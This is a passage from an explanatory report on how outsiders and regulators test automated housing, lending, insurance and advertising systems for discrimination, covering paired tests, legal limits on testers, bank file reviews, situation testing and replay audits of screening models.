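The measured difference between two audiences is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2m, where m is the share of people misclassified. If the method misclassified 15% of people, a true variance of 14% would appear as 9.8% and meet the target. The real error rates may be lower and are unlikely to be the same for every group, but keeping the variance by estimated race within 10% does not guarantee that the variance by actual race is within 10%.

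The settlement also required an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, which checked how Meta had sampled the eligible audience, estimated race, added up the views and calculated the variance. Data on individual deliveries were not available for the reporting period, so Guidehouse built an artificial dataset representing ten days of advertisements to supplement Meta's totals. Guidehouse still had far more information than an ordinary advertiser and could check the calculation, but the underlying counts came from Meta. It issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, and Meta said that the first two had found it in compliance.

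The settlement covered only housing, but Meta extended the system to American job and credit advertisements in 2023. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica the settlement showed that fixing algorithmic bias had always been feasible and that only the will to do it was missing. Meta did build a correction once the government pressed it to, but his claim seems too strong. Ali and colleagues had found that budgets and competition skew delivery even when the content stays the same, so a platform has to correct for market forces as well as for its own predictions.

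Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the reviewer can no longer rely on a court to enforce its requests for data, and outsiders must again buy advertisements to test whether delivery remains balanced. Such tests are affordable at the 2019 price, but they require Meta to still let advertisers upload an audience and see results by region.

### Quotes for borrowers and drivers

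Online lenders and insurers often quote a provisional price before they verify the customer's answers, so a tester can fill in the same form twice with one answer changed. This is much closer to the original paired test.

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested Upstart, an online lender whose model considered education as well as credit history. Its report, *Educational Redlining*, compared quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in the college they had attended. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, where many students are Hispanic, would have paid at least $1,724 more than the New York University graduate.

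Upstart disputed the report's conclusions and pointed to its own fair lending tests, whose results it shared with the federal consumer finance regulator. The report and Upstart's tests partly measured different things. The report's quotes showed that changing the college changed the price, while Upstart's tests compared results across groups of applicants. Those group results could be similar even if some Howard graduates paid more than they would have with a degree from another college.

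The comparison did not vary anyone's race either. College is a possible proxy, but three colleges are too few to show which differences between them affected the quotes. A mostly white college whose graduates had similar earnings or test scores might have produced the same high quote as Howard. Getting quotes for a hundred colleges would help settle this by letting a tester check whether price rose with the share of Black students among otherwise similar colleges. Even if it didn't, a rule based on test scores could cause disparate impact, and measuring that would require data on Upstart's real applicants. Upstart later agreed to let an independent monitor examine its lending.

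Researchers could run a cleaner test on car insurance in Italy because the forms ask for the protected traits directly. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris and co-authors (2021) collected quotes, mainly from a popular price comparison website, changing the driver's birthplace and gender while keeping the other details the same. Both traits directly affected the price, despite national and international rules against using them. Insurers often charged more to drivers born abroad or in certain Italian cities. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos was quoted €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

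The form asks where the driver was born, and the price changes when the tester changes the answer, so the result doesn't depend on what a name or a college signals. The researchers also took some quotes from one insurer's own website and found the same direct influence of birthplace, so the comparison site was not the sole cause.

Drivers with riskier profiles also saw fewer quotes. An auditor who compared only prices would miss this, just as a housing tester who asked only about rent would miss discrimination in the number of homes offered. Suppose five insurers quote one driver and only the two cheapest quote another. The second driver has a lower average price but much less choice. Audits should therefore count a missing quote as a result in its own right.

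### Explicit rules and inferred race

Some automated systems apply a rule that a tester can expose with very few attempts. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) lists 15 American legal actions over algorithms. One concerned iTutor, a tutoring company whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. After the software turned down one applicant, she ran a paired test on her own by submitting the same application with a later date of birth, and was offered an interview.

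In 2023 Open Communities, a fair housing group near Chicago, sued the property manager Harbor Group Management and the supplier of its leasing chatbot. The group alleged that the chatbot automatically turned away people who planned to pay with a housing voucher. The case ended in a court-approved settlement in early 2024.

A tester barely needs a matched pair to find out whether a rental chatbot turns away voucher holders. She can tell the chatbot that she has a voucher, and if it replies that the property does not accept them, she has the rule in writing. She can send a second message without mentioning a voucher to rule out the possibility that the apartment had already been rented.

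The Fair Housing Act does not list vouchers among its protected traits. Illinois has protected renters' source of income since 2023, so refusing vouchers there can itself break state law. For its claim under the federal Act, Open Communities argued that refusing vouchers falls more heavily on Black renters, a claim of disparate impact. An outsider can gather much of the evidence for such a claim, because the rule appears in the chatbot's replies and HUD publishes figures on the race of voucher holders. Outside tests of disparate impact are rarely this easy, because outsiders can't see the rules of most systems.

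Testing whether the same chatbot treats people differently because of their apparent race is much harder. The tester has to send matching messages under different names, and the chatbot may offer viewings only slightly less often to one group. If it offers a viewing to 90% of people with white names and 85% of those with Black names, an auditor would need about 1,350 inquiries for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, according to the sample-size formula given earlier for group comparisons.

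Staff at a single company may notice that many messages, and each false booking can take a viewing slot from a real renter. Vecchione and colleagues similarly note that in hiring tests, reading one more résumé adds little work for an employer, but interviewing a tester may displace a genuine candidate. A tester can limit the harm by stopping once the chatbot offers a time.

The chatbot might treat people the same regardless of their names and still turn away everyone with a voucher, so a tester needs to report the name test and the voucher test separately, even when running both in the same week.

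### What an outsider can set

Outside tests have worked best where the system responds before verifying the user's identity and the tester can control the inputs that matter. The Italian insurance forms met both conditions. A leasing chatbot meets them for anything a renter would put in a message. Browser profiles are less reliable because a tester sets the browsing history but can't be sure what a website infers from it. On Facebook, researchers could control everything about the advertisement but almost nothing about individual users, so they measured results for groups.

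The first condition limits what a test can show, because the company may change a price quoted before verification once it has checked the customer's records. The Upstart comparison shows what a borrower would have been offered on the screen, which matters because a high quote can discourage people, but it does not show what borrowers with those degrees finally paid.

Chien and colleagues name barriers to information and missing data on protected groups as two of the five areas where legal investigations most need help from researchers. An otherwise easy test becomes difficult if a company requires users to log in, verifies their phone numbers or blocks automated visits. Computer-access law may also discourage researchers from getting around these measures.

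Tenant screening meets neither condition. The company requires a real identity before it scores anyone, and it uses records that the tester did not create. Two real volunteers would get scores, but no organiser could match their credit, court and rental histories to each other.

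## Why testers cannot submit full applications

A tester could answer the first questions on an apartment or mortgage application from a script. The landlord or lender then checks who the applicant is, and most of what affects the decision after that comes from records that a script cannot supply. The table shows the steps in both kinds of application, from the form to the decision.

| Step | Rental application | Mortgage application | What a tester can do |
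|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Name, income, job, past addresses | The same, plus debts, savings, the property and the loan amount | Match the answers |
| Proof | Identity document, pay slips | Identity document, pay slips, bank statements | Supply genuine documents only as herself |
| Records | Credit, eviction and criminal records | Credit reports and an estimate of the property's value | Nothing |
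| Score | A tenant-screening score, often compared with the landlord's minimum | A finding from an underwriting model | Usually not even see it |
| Decision | The landlord accepts or refuses | The lender approves, refuses or sets a price | See the answer, and ask for reasons if a lender refuses |

### Records that no organiser can match

Suppose two testers, one Black and one white, apply for the same $1,500 apartment, and organisers assign each an income of $5,000 a month. If the applicants are invented people, the test fails at the second step because neither has genuine documents. Some companies check more than documents. TechEquity found that Tract, a data firm, advertised facial recognition to verify renters' identities.

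If the screening company searched for these two people anyway, it should find nothing. The two empty files would match, but the test would show only how the system treats people with no history. The search might also return somebody else's record. The Markup's *An Algorithm Can Deny You Housing* (2020) describes a company that looked for Terrence Enright by searching for "Enright, Ter*" and "Terrence, Enr*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. The company attached the eviction record of a Teri Enwright in another state.

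Errors like this make names a poor signal of ethnicity at this stage. More than 12 million Latinos in the United States share just 26 surnames, so a search under a common Hispanic name covers more strangers whose records could be mistaken for the applicant's. If the Hispanic tester got a lower score, the cause might be a mismatched record rather than the model's response to ethnicity. A mismatch would still harm Hispanic renters, but an auditor would need to see the records to know which problem to report.

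Real people have records, but two people's records almost never match. If a file had only ten fields, each with five equally common values that varied independently, two strangers would match on all ten about once in 5¹⁰, or 9.8 million, tries. An organiser with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white volunteers could form a million different pairs and would still probably find no match. Matches are more common when fields are correlated, as they are in real files, where someone who has paid one bill late has often paid others late. But real files also have far more than ten fields. Rent Butter, another company in TechEquity's report, analyses applicants' bank transactions, and no two people have the same transactions.

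If organisers paired volunteers who had the same credit score and no court records, a screening model might still treat them differently, because two people can have a score of 640 for different reasons. The closest matches would also be among people with nothing bad on file, who usually pass, while the applicants for whom screening matters most would be the hardest to pair.

Suppose the landlord accepts the white volunteer and refuses the Black one. The volunteers can't see what led to the decision. The software may have found an old eviction case, which can stay on a background check for years even after a court dismisses it, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening*. Or the landlord may have overridden the score. The result also depends on the landlord's minimum score. If the white volunteer scored 610 and the Black volunteer 590, a minimum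 of 600 would separate them, while a minimum of 580 would let both through and one of 620 would exclude both.

Two testers applying for mortgages also could not normally both have a contract to buy the same house, so their applications would differ in the property as well as in the borrower.

### False statements to lenders

Even if organisers could build two matching loan files, submitting them could be a crime. Section 1014 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to knowingly make a false statement to a covered lender to influence its decision about an application or loan. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and 30 years in prison. Covered lenders include federally insured banks and credit unions and, since 2009, mortgage lending businesses.

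Prosecutors do not have to prove that the lender believed a false statement or lost money, according to the Justice Department's *Elements of Offense of False Statements*. So a tester who planned to withdraw before taking any money could still be guilty.

The leading guidance on testers comes from 1994, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, was planning its own paired tests. Its testers would pose as borrowers and give banks false names, jobs, incomes and credit histories, so the agency asked whether the testers would be breaking the law.

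The Justice Department's *OCC Mortgage Lending Testing Program* (1994) concluded that testers would not violate the federal law against making false statements to influence a bank's loan decision, because they would only ask for information. They did not intend to apply for a loan and would not fill in any form, even if the bank asked them to. The department also concluded that testers would not violate the laws against bank fraud, false entries in bank records and false statements in federal matters.

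This reasoning protects a test only because the test stops early. A tester who submits an invented application to see whether the bank will approve it does want the bank to act on it. The opinion does not consider whether she could argue that she wants to observe the decision and does not care which way it goes. An organiser would be unwise to rely on that argument when a prison sentence is possible.

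Under federal credit rules, a bank can turn a tester's inquiry into an application by telling her on the spot that she would not qualify. The department thought this would not make the tester guilty of a crime, because section 1014 depends on what the borrower says and intends, not on how the bank responds.

The Justice Department limited the opinion to the official programme, which it compared to a police sting, and warned that other people who made false statements in early inquiries could break the law if they had the necessary intent. A private group whose testers stop at the same point can make much the same argument about intent, but it does not have the department's assurance. The opinion also did not address state law.

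Ordinary housing tests are legally safer. The same opinion described testing as a well-established way to find discrimination in sales and rentals, citing the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Havens Realty v. Coleman*. Asking a landlord whether an apartment is available involves no loan, and section 1014 does not cover private landlords. But the law is less settled for a tester who submits a false rental application, which would probably also trigger a search of somebody's records.

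### Who may obtain a credit or screening report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 controls who can get those records. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, a reporting agency may supply a report on someone only for a listed purpose, and nobody may obtain or use one for any other purpose. The list includes a loan to that person, a business transaction the person started, and the person's own written instructions. Regulators apply the Act to tenant-screening companies as well as credit bureaus.

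The Fair Credit Reporting Act lists the purposes for which an agency may supply a consumer report, and testing for discrimination is not among them. A fair housing group therefore cannot order reports on thousands of renters and look for pairs with similar histories, unless each renter has agreed in writing. Even then, the Act permits the agency to supply the report but does not require it to, so the agency could refuse.

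Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (15 U.S.C. § 1681q), knowingly and wilfully obtaining information about a consumer from a reporting agency under false pretences is punishable by up to two years in prison. A tester who applied with another real person's details would clearly risk prosecution. The risk is less clear if the applicant is wholly invented. No such consumer exists, and the report goes to the landlord rather than the tester, but the search may return information about a real stranger. The Act's text does not settle whether the tester has then obtained that information.

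### Website terms and computer access

Many websites forbid false information or fake accounts in their terms of service. A company can close the account of someone who breaks these terms, and may be able to sue. For years researchers also worried about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which bars people from obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding their authorized access.

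Four researchers and a journalism organisation challenged the law in 2016. Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios were studying whether property websites discriminate. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove planned to create fictitious job seekers and fictitious jobs on hiring sites and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. They would label the profiles as fake so that real users would not waste time on them. In a 2018 ruling, *Sandvig v. Sessions*, the judge likened such audits to classical paired testing, but thought at that stage that the law covered fictitious accounts.

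He changed his mind two years later. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, March 2020), he held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Act. Terms are long and change often, and few people read them, so they give poor warning of criminal liability. Criminal enforcement also "risks turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction", he wrote. He distinguished terms from barriers such as passwords, which do separate public parts of the internet from private ones, and noted that breaking terms might still have civil consequences.

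The judge agreed with the researchers but dismissed the case as moot, so they got no order protecting them. *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016), a case summary by the ACLU of D.C., which represented them, describes the ruling as just one judge's opinion. The researchers appealed, then paused the appeal while the Supreme Court considered a similar question.

That case concerned Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who searched a police database for a licence plate at a local man's request. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy forbade using it for improper purposes. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Van Buren v. United States* that he had not broken the Act. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so someone who has access to part of a computer does not commit this crime by using that access for a forbidden purpose.

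The ACLU of D.C. took this as confirmation of its victory and dropped the appeal. The law professor Paul Ohm is more cautious in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. He points to a footnote in which the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized, or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. He still expects courts to rule that terms of service alone rarely, if ever, do so. He is less sure about a letter from a company telling a particular user to stay away, and argues that perhaps it should.

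Ohm's reading fits the footnote better. A researcher who breaks an open website's rule against fake profiles now runs a fairly small risk under this Act. The risk is larger if she gets around a password or continues after the company tells her to stop.

These rulings concern only access to computers. An online mortgage form is both a web page and a loan application, so a tester who enters false answers might be safe under *Van Buren* and still violate section 1014. Similarly, the right to open an account on a rental website does not include a right to obtain anyone's credit report.

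### Fees, fraud checks and small numbers

Even if the organisers found a lawful way to submit full applications, they would still have to pay for them. By the formula given earlier, they would need 2,750 applications to detect a difference between approval rates of 70% and 65%. If each one cost $50, the fees would total $137,500.

The applications also interfere with each other. A landlord can show an apartment to two testers but rent it to only one. If he accepts the white tester on Monday, he cannot offer it to the Black tester on Tuesday. If the first tester withdraws to free the apartment, the landlord loses time, and a real renter may have gone elsewhere.

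One landlord seldom provides enough trials. Even if every pair produced a difference, the white tester would have to get the better result in five pairs in a row before chance became an unlikely explanation. Random decisions would produce that streak one time in 32. Five pairs require ten applications to a landlord who may have one vacancy a year. Organisers could combine results from many landlords who use the same screening company, but those landlords may have chosen different minimum scores and may override the software in different ways.

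Fraud checks are another difficulty because they may look for applications that resemble each other too closely, as the two in a matched pair do. If the software accepts the first application and flags the second as a duplicate, the organisers might attribute the difference to race when it was caused by the order of submission.

A volunteer's credit file can change between applications. Some credit checks leave an inquiry on it, which can lower her score by a few points. A volunteer with a score of 652 on her first application might fall below a landlord's minimum of 650 by her fifth. Other checks don't affect the score, but she may not know in advance which kind a landlord uses.

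The screening company may also update its model between the two applications, and the update could then cause a difference in outcome. Randomising which tester goes first, as HUD's audits did from 1989, keeps such changes from favouring one group on average across many pairs, but it does not help an enforcement organisation that has only one pair.

### Quotes and volunteers

The closest lawful substitute for a full loan application is a prequalification quote, a provisional offer that many lenders give before a formal application. A volunteer can request one under her own name, and the lender can often check her credit without affecting her score. Her quote then reflects a real credit history, unlike the quotes for hypothetical borrowers described earlier.

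It is less clear whether a tester could lawfully enter invented answers on a prequalification form. The bank testers in the 1994 opinion filled in no documents, so the department's reasoning does not clearly cover an online form. Testers could avoid this legal question by answering truthfully. But a truthful volunteer can't change her race and can change few other facts, so she can compare her own quotes only on things such as the loan amount. Comparing her quotes with another volunteer's brings back the problem of unmatched files.

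Volunteers can also complete full applications if they tell the truth throughout, including about their plans. A mortgage form, for example, may ask whether the borrower will live in the home. The best volunteers are therefore people who are already looking for a home or a loan. They would pay the fee and accept the credit check anyway, and their applications do not waste a landlord's time.

With enough volunteers, researchers could compare Black and white applicants who have similar incomes and credit scores. This would be a group comparison, not a paired test, and unmeasured differences in the applicants' records could still explain the result. People who volunteer may also have had unusually bad experiences. A single volunteer's case can still justify an investigation. In Chien and colleagues' list, the actions over SafeRent's tenant scores and Navy Federal Credit Union's mortgage decisions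 came from real applicants.

### Donated reports and The Markup's search

Volunteers can also give researchers their screening reports. A landlord who turns someone down because of a report does not have to hand it over, but federal law requires him to name the company that produced it, and the renter can request the report from that company. These reports are one of the few ways an outsider can learn which records the software found and whether those records belong to the right person.

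Donated reports would be good evidence of errors but weaker evidence of discrimination. According to TechEquity, companies often withhold the data behind their scores from both landlords and applicants, so a report may list an eviction case without showing how much it lowered the score. It may also omit the landlord's minimum score. The collection would also contain too many refusals, because accepted renters get no such notice and many would not know which of roughly 2,000 screening companies to ask. Without accepted applicants' reports, researchers cannot tell whether people with similar records fared differently.

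In 2020 The Markup tried to get fuller data from government. Its reporter Lauren Kirchner sent public records requests to 88 public housing authorities, the local agencies that run subsidised housing, asking for their contracts with screening companies and for information about whom they had accepted and rejected, and why. She and a colleague had previously used similar data to find racial bias in the risk scores that courts use for criminal defendants. This time, privacy laws covering people who receive public benefits prevented them from getting the data.

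They looked at lawsuits instead. Kirchner went through hundreds of cases in which applicants had sued screening companies over inaccurate reports, and another journalist wrote a program to download the complaints and search their text. They found about 150 relevant cases. In one, a screening report on Marco Fernandez, who worked for the military and had a top-secret security clearance, included information about Mario Fernandez Santana, a man in Mexico who had a different date of birth and was on a federal watch list.

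The lawsuits showed how some companies matched records carelessly. They could not show how often this happened, or whether it happened more to one group than to another, because few of the people landlords refuse ever sue, and those who do are not typical. The industry's trade association said that the errors were not evidence of a systemic problem. The Markup could not check this, since the companies do not publish their error rates. The companies almost always settle the lawsuits, and lawyers for the renters said that the settlements typically require their clients to keep quiet.

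## Matched comparisons using the operator's records or model

A bank or tenant-screening company holds thousands of complete applications, the records behind them and the decisions that followed, a collection that an outside tester cannot put together. Someone with inside access can search those files for applicants who match, or change one field in a file and run it through the model again.

### Comparing loan files

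Federal bank examiners search for matches by hand in a comparative file review. They follow joint procedures from 2009, which the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, publishes for its staff. The examiners usually take a year of decisions on one type of loan and draw two samples: refused applicants from a protected group and approved applicants from a comparison group. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook based on the same procedures, sets a minimum of five refusals and 20 approvals. At a large bank, examiners may read as many as 150 refusals and 300 approvals.

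They then set aside applicants who were clearly qualified or clearly unqualified. Regulators have found that discrimination is more likely among the marginal applicants who remain, including discrimination in how much help loan officers give them.

For each reason the lender gave for refusing people, examiners rank the refused applicants, and the benchmark is the one who came closest to qualifying. If the lender approved someone from the comparison group who was no better qualified than the benchmark on that point, it has to explain why. In the invented example below, the lender limits monthly debt payments to 43% of income.

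| Applicant | Debt payments as share of income | Years as a customer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicant A | 44% | 0 | Refused |
| Black applicant B | 46% | 12 | Refused |
| Black applicant C | 49% | 3 | Refused |
| White applicant D | 45% | 10 | Approved |
| White applicant E | 47% | 9 | Approved |

Applicant A is the benchmark. D and E both had heavier debts than A, so the lender must explain both approvals. It replies that it makes exceptions for long-standing customers. That would explain why D and E did better than A, who was new to the bank. But B had lighter debts than E and had been a customer for longer, so the exception doesn't explain why E did better than B, which makes B and E the examiners' matched pair.

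Examiners also adjust for any help the lender gave. In an example from the procedures, a lender counts one applicant's short-term overtime as income, which lowers his debt ratio to 42%. It refuses a protected-group applicant at 46%, although counting her overtime would have lowered her ratio to 41%. The examiners use 41% for her, because otherwise the lender's help to him would make the two files look different.

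A lender can nearly always find some difference between two applicants after the decision. Examiners therefore record every explanation the lender offers and accept a reason only if the lender relied on it at the time. They also check whether the lender applied it consistently. If the lender says its decisions were erratic, it has to show that similar applicants from the protected group benefited from the inconsistency about as often as other applicants. Under the OCC handbook, a clear instance of apparent disparate treatment counts as an apparent violation even if it rests on only two files.

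According to the handbook, a bank may have a legitimate reason to lend to an otherwise unqualified celebrity or a relative of an important customer. If most of the bank's important customers are white, most of those relatives will be too, and comparing files will not show whether the favour is fair.

File review is also much better at checking loan officers than models. Where a lawful credit score alone decides the outcome, examiners treat two applicants as similarly situated only if they match on everything the score uses. Examiners instead look at what staff did before and after the scoring. One check compares 50 refused applicants from the protected group who scored just below the cutoff with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it, to see whether staff helped the approved group improve their data. Another looks at overrides, where staff reversed the score's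 result. A score that unfairly marked down every Black applicant by 20 points could pass both checks. The OCC has economists who can review the model itself, but that review is separate from file review.

### Nearest neighbours in past decisions

Situation testing is another name for paired testing. In 2011 Luong, Ruggieri and Turini turned it into a method for searching past decisions by computer. Take a woman who applied for a loan. The program finds the k women whose applications were most like hers and the k men whose applications were most like hers, and compares how often the lender refused each set. If the two refusal rates are p₁ for the women and p₂ for the men, the gap is

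Δp = p₁ − p₂

The program flags her case if the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, which is often zero. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, add a check for chance. With a tolerance of zero and the usual 5% level, a gap is statistically significant if it is larger than

1.645 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k)

Suppose the lender refused nine of the 15 nearest women and two of the 15 nearest men. The refusal rates differ by 47 percentage points, which exceeds the margin of 25, so the program flags the case.

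Everything depends on what "most like hers" means. The standard distance between two applicants is an average over the n inputs:

d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

For a number, such as a credit score, each dᵢ is the difference between the two applicants' values divided by the range of values in the data. For a category, such as a postcode, dᵢ is 0 if the applicants match and 1 if they don't. Having different postcodes therefore separates two applicants as much as having the highest and lowest credit scores in the data.

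The invented rule from earlier requires a score of 650 and deducts 40 points in certain postcodes. A Black applicant with a score of 670 lives in a penalised postcode, as do ten other Black applicants with the same score. The rule refuses all eleven. The lender's files also contain two sets of ten white applicants. Scores in the data range from 500 to 800.

| White applicants | Decision | Distance using score and postcode | Distance using score alone |
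|---|---|---|---|
| Score 670, other postcode | Approved | 0.50 | 0 |
| Score 640, same postcode | Refused | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With k set to ten and postcode included, the program picks the white applicants with scores of 640. Everybody in both sets was turned down, so the gap in rejection rates is zero. Without postcode, it picks those with scores of 670, and the gap is 100 percentage points, even though the operator's decisions are the same in both cases.

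Researchers have tried to choose the inputs and weights more carefully. Zhang, Wu and Wu's *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (2016) uses a causal diagram to guide the search for similar applicants. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes a method by Lenders and Calders in which a program learns the weights from data. Both approaches still require judgement because, as *What's fair about individual fairness* (2021) points out, someone has to decide which features it is fair to count before building the measure. A program that learned weights from the postcode rule's own decisions might well give postcode a large weight, and so hide the penalty.

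Even a sensible measure can raise false alarms. Alvarez and Ruggieri simulated 5,000 loan applicants and a bank that approved anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance came to more than $225,000. The rule did not use sex, so changing only an applicant's sex could not have changed the result. With k set to 15, ordinary situation testing still flagged 55 of the 1,712 women.

The averages in their results suggest that the women were flagged because their nearest female and male matches, though very similar, fell on opposite sides of the bank's cutoff. In the flagged cases, the nearest women had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, which comes to about $224,800 under the bank's formula. The nearest men averaged $96,182 and $26,347, or about $227,900. The gap was statistically significant for 44 of the 55 women because the test accounts for chance but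 not for a poor match. Flags like these are a reason to look at the file, but they do not establish disparate treatment.

Alvarez and Ruggieri's own method deliberately lets the rest of the file differ, partly in response to Kohler-Hausmann's objection that holding everything else equal ignores how sex or race shaped it. In their invented data, being a woman lowers an applicant's salary and savings. The method uses a causal model to estimate what each woman's file would have contained had she been a man, then looks for men whose files resemble that estimate. For example, it compares a woman earning $35,000 with men earning about $50,800.

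They also tried both methods on survey data from 21,790 American law school applicants, using an admissions rule they made up from grades and test scores. The table shows how many people each method flagged with k set to 15.

| Applicants tested | Compared with similar applicants | Compared with the estimated counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Women seeking loans | 55 | 288 |
| Non-white law school applicants | 33 | 256 |
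| Women applying to law school | 77 | 78 |

Changing the comparator multiplied the flagged cases by five among women seeking loans and by nearly eight among non-white law school applicants, though the decisions stayed the same. Most of the extra cases concern unequal circumstances before anyone applied. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed the method with European indirect discrimination law in mind, and in American terms it is closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment. The method also needs a causal model of how sex or race affects salaries or test scores. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no true model to check it against, only a view that the people involved can agree on, so a lender accused on this basis would surely dispute the model first.

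The results also depend on k, the number of neighbours. When k rose from 15 to 250, ordinary situation testing flagged 204 loan cases instead of 55. As k approaches the size of the whole file, the gap becomes the plain difference between the two groups' refusal rates, and the comparison is no longer matched.

Their method flagged 130 non-white women when it treated them as a single group, but only eight when it had to find discrimination by race and by sex separately. An auditor who runs one matched test for race and another for sex can therefore miss most of the discrimination against people in both groups.

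### A replay test for tenant screening

An auditor with access to the model can make an exact match instead of searching for a near one. In a replay test, she changes chosen fields in a stored or synthetic file and runs it through the operator's model again. For example, a tenant-screening company could let an auditor test its score this way.

An auditor of a tenant-screening model might start with 1,000 real applications from the past year. About 700 should have scores close to the minimums that landlords set, because a small change in score alters the outcome only there. The other 300 should be a random sample, to show how large the effects are for ordinary applicants. Each file must contain everything the model received, including the credit, eviction and criminal records that the company's search returned. The auditor also needs the version of the model that the company used when it scored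 each application.

Before changing any files, the auditor reruns each one as it is. The score should match the original. If it doesn't, the stored file is missing something or the operator has given her a different model, and she should resolve that before continuing.

She then changes four things, with the retrieved records held fixed:

- the applicant's name, using names that signal race but suggest similar class backgrounds
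- the postcode of the current address
- the language in which the applicant filled in the form
- whether a housing voucher will pay part of the rent

An auditor can change one field at a time to find which fields affect the decision, and change several together to see how the system treats people who differ in several ways at once, as real applicants do. Testing every combination of four fields with two settings each requires 2⁴ = 16 versions of each file, for 16,000 runs in all.

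Suppose an applicant scores 615 and the landlord's minimum is 600. A typically Black name costs her 5 points and a different postcode costs her 15. With either change alone she still passes, at 610 or 600. With both she gets 595 and fails, so a test that varied one field at a time would have found no change in the decision. The auditor can also check whether the two effects simply add up:

f(both) − f(name only) − f(postcode only) + f(neither) = 595 − 610 − 600 + 615 = 0

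A result other than zero would mean that the effect of the name depends on the postcode.

For each file, the auditor should record the score, the recommendation, the landlord's minimum score that day, any other rules the landlord had turned on, and the landlord's final decision. She can then count how many outcomes each change would reverse at each minimum in use.

| Result | What it suggests | What to do next |
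|---|---|---|
| Changing the name alone lowers the score | The model responds to a signal of race, which is strong evidence of disparate treatment | Repeat with many names, to rule out class |
| Changing the postcode or language lowers the score | The field may be a proxy | Try many values, and ask why the model uses it |
| Changing the voucher lowers the score | The model penalises a source of income | Check local law, and who holds vouchers |
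| No change lowers the score | The model ignores these fields at the values tested | Compare results for whole groups |
| The score stays the same but landlords' decisions differ | The landlords may be the cause | Review their overrides, as bank examiners do |

To find out whether postcode is a proxy for race, the auditor could run each file with 200 different postcodes. If, among areas with similar rents and eviction rates, the penalty is larger where the share of Black residents is higher, the company will struggle to explain it by the risk of unpaid rent.

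She should not search for records again under the changed names, because that would return strangers' files. To test the search itself, she can keep the original names and use dates of birth and past addresses to check whether the records it returned belong to the applicants.

Lenders already look for proxies, but usually by examining a model's inputs instead of replaying files. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders do this. Teams typically ask whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then whether it correlates closely with a protected trait. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. These checks are useful, but inputs that look harmless individually can still reveal race in combination.

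Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated fair lending team, although the tests varied widely. People who agree to be interviewed about compliance may well come from better-run firms. Still, Black and colleagues attribute the work mainly to regular visits from examiners, who visit companies that give credit but not vendors of credit scores. A tenant-screening company doesn't give credit either, so something other than these visits would probably have to prompt its replay test.

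### How much access is enough

These methods need different things from the operator.

| Access | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries to the model | Replay tests on invented files | Whether the files resemble real ones, and whether the company uses the same model |
| Stored inputs | Replay tests on real files with their records fixed | What landlords or loan officers did with the result |
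| Decisions, cutoffs and overrides | File review and situation testing, once the auditor knows applicants' traits | Why the model gave a particular score |
| Applicants' protected traits | Choosing comparators, and comparing groups | How good the data are, if the company estimated race |
| Code, weights and internal calculations | Checking directly whether the model uses an input | How people use the score |

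File review and situation testing require the real applicant's race, but a replay test that changes names does not. Mortgage lenders record applicants' race for the government. For most other loans, examiners have to use substitutes such as surnames.

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an AI system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by sampling them, and that the results depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. They add that the auditor cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to queries. It argues that query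 access is the minimum an informative audit needs, but that it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and suits AI well because a system can answer the same question repeatedly.

The case for queries looks stronger for scoring models. Casper and colleagues draw mostly on language and image models, whose inputs are almost unlimited. A tenant-screening score may have a few dozen inputs, so an auditor can be fairly thorough in testing those that might signal race. But she lacks proof that the model she queried is the one that scored real applicants. The stored inputs and scores provide that proof, so they probably add more to a screening audit than the model's weights would.

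A leasing chatbot calls for a different check, like the one Casper and colleagues discuss for finding out whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Queries can only produce examples, but an auditor with access to the model's internal calculations can train a small program to predict from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program can't, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The same check would work for race. A successful prediction wouldn't show that the chatbot treats renters differently by race, since a model may encode a renter's race without using it. These techniques are also still developing, and a failed prediction might mean only that the small program was too simple.

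### Testing with a platform's help

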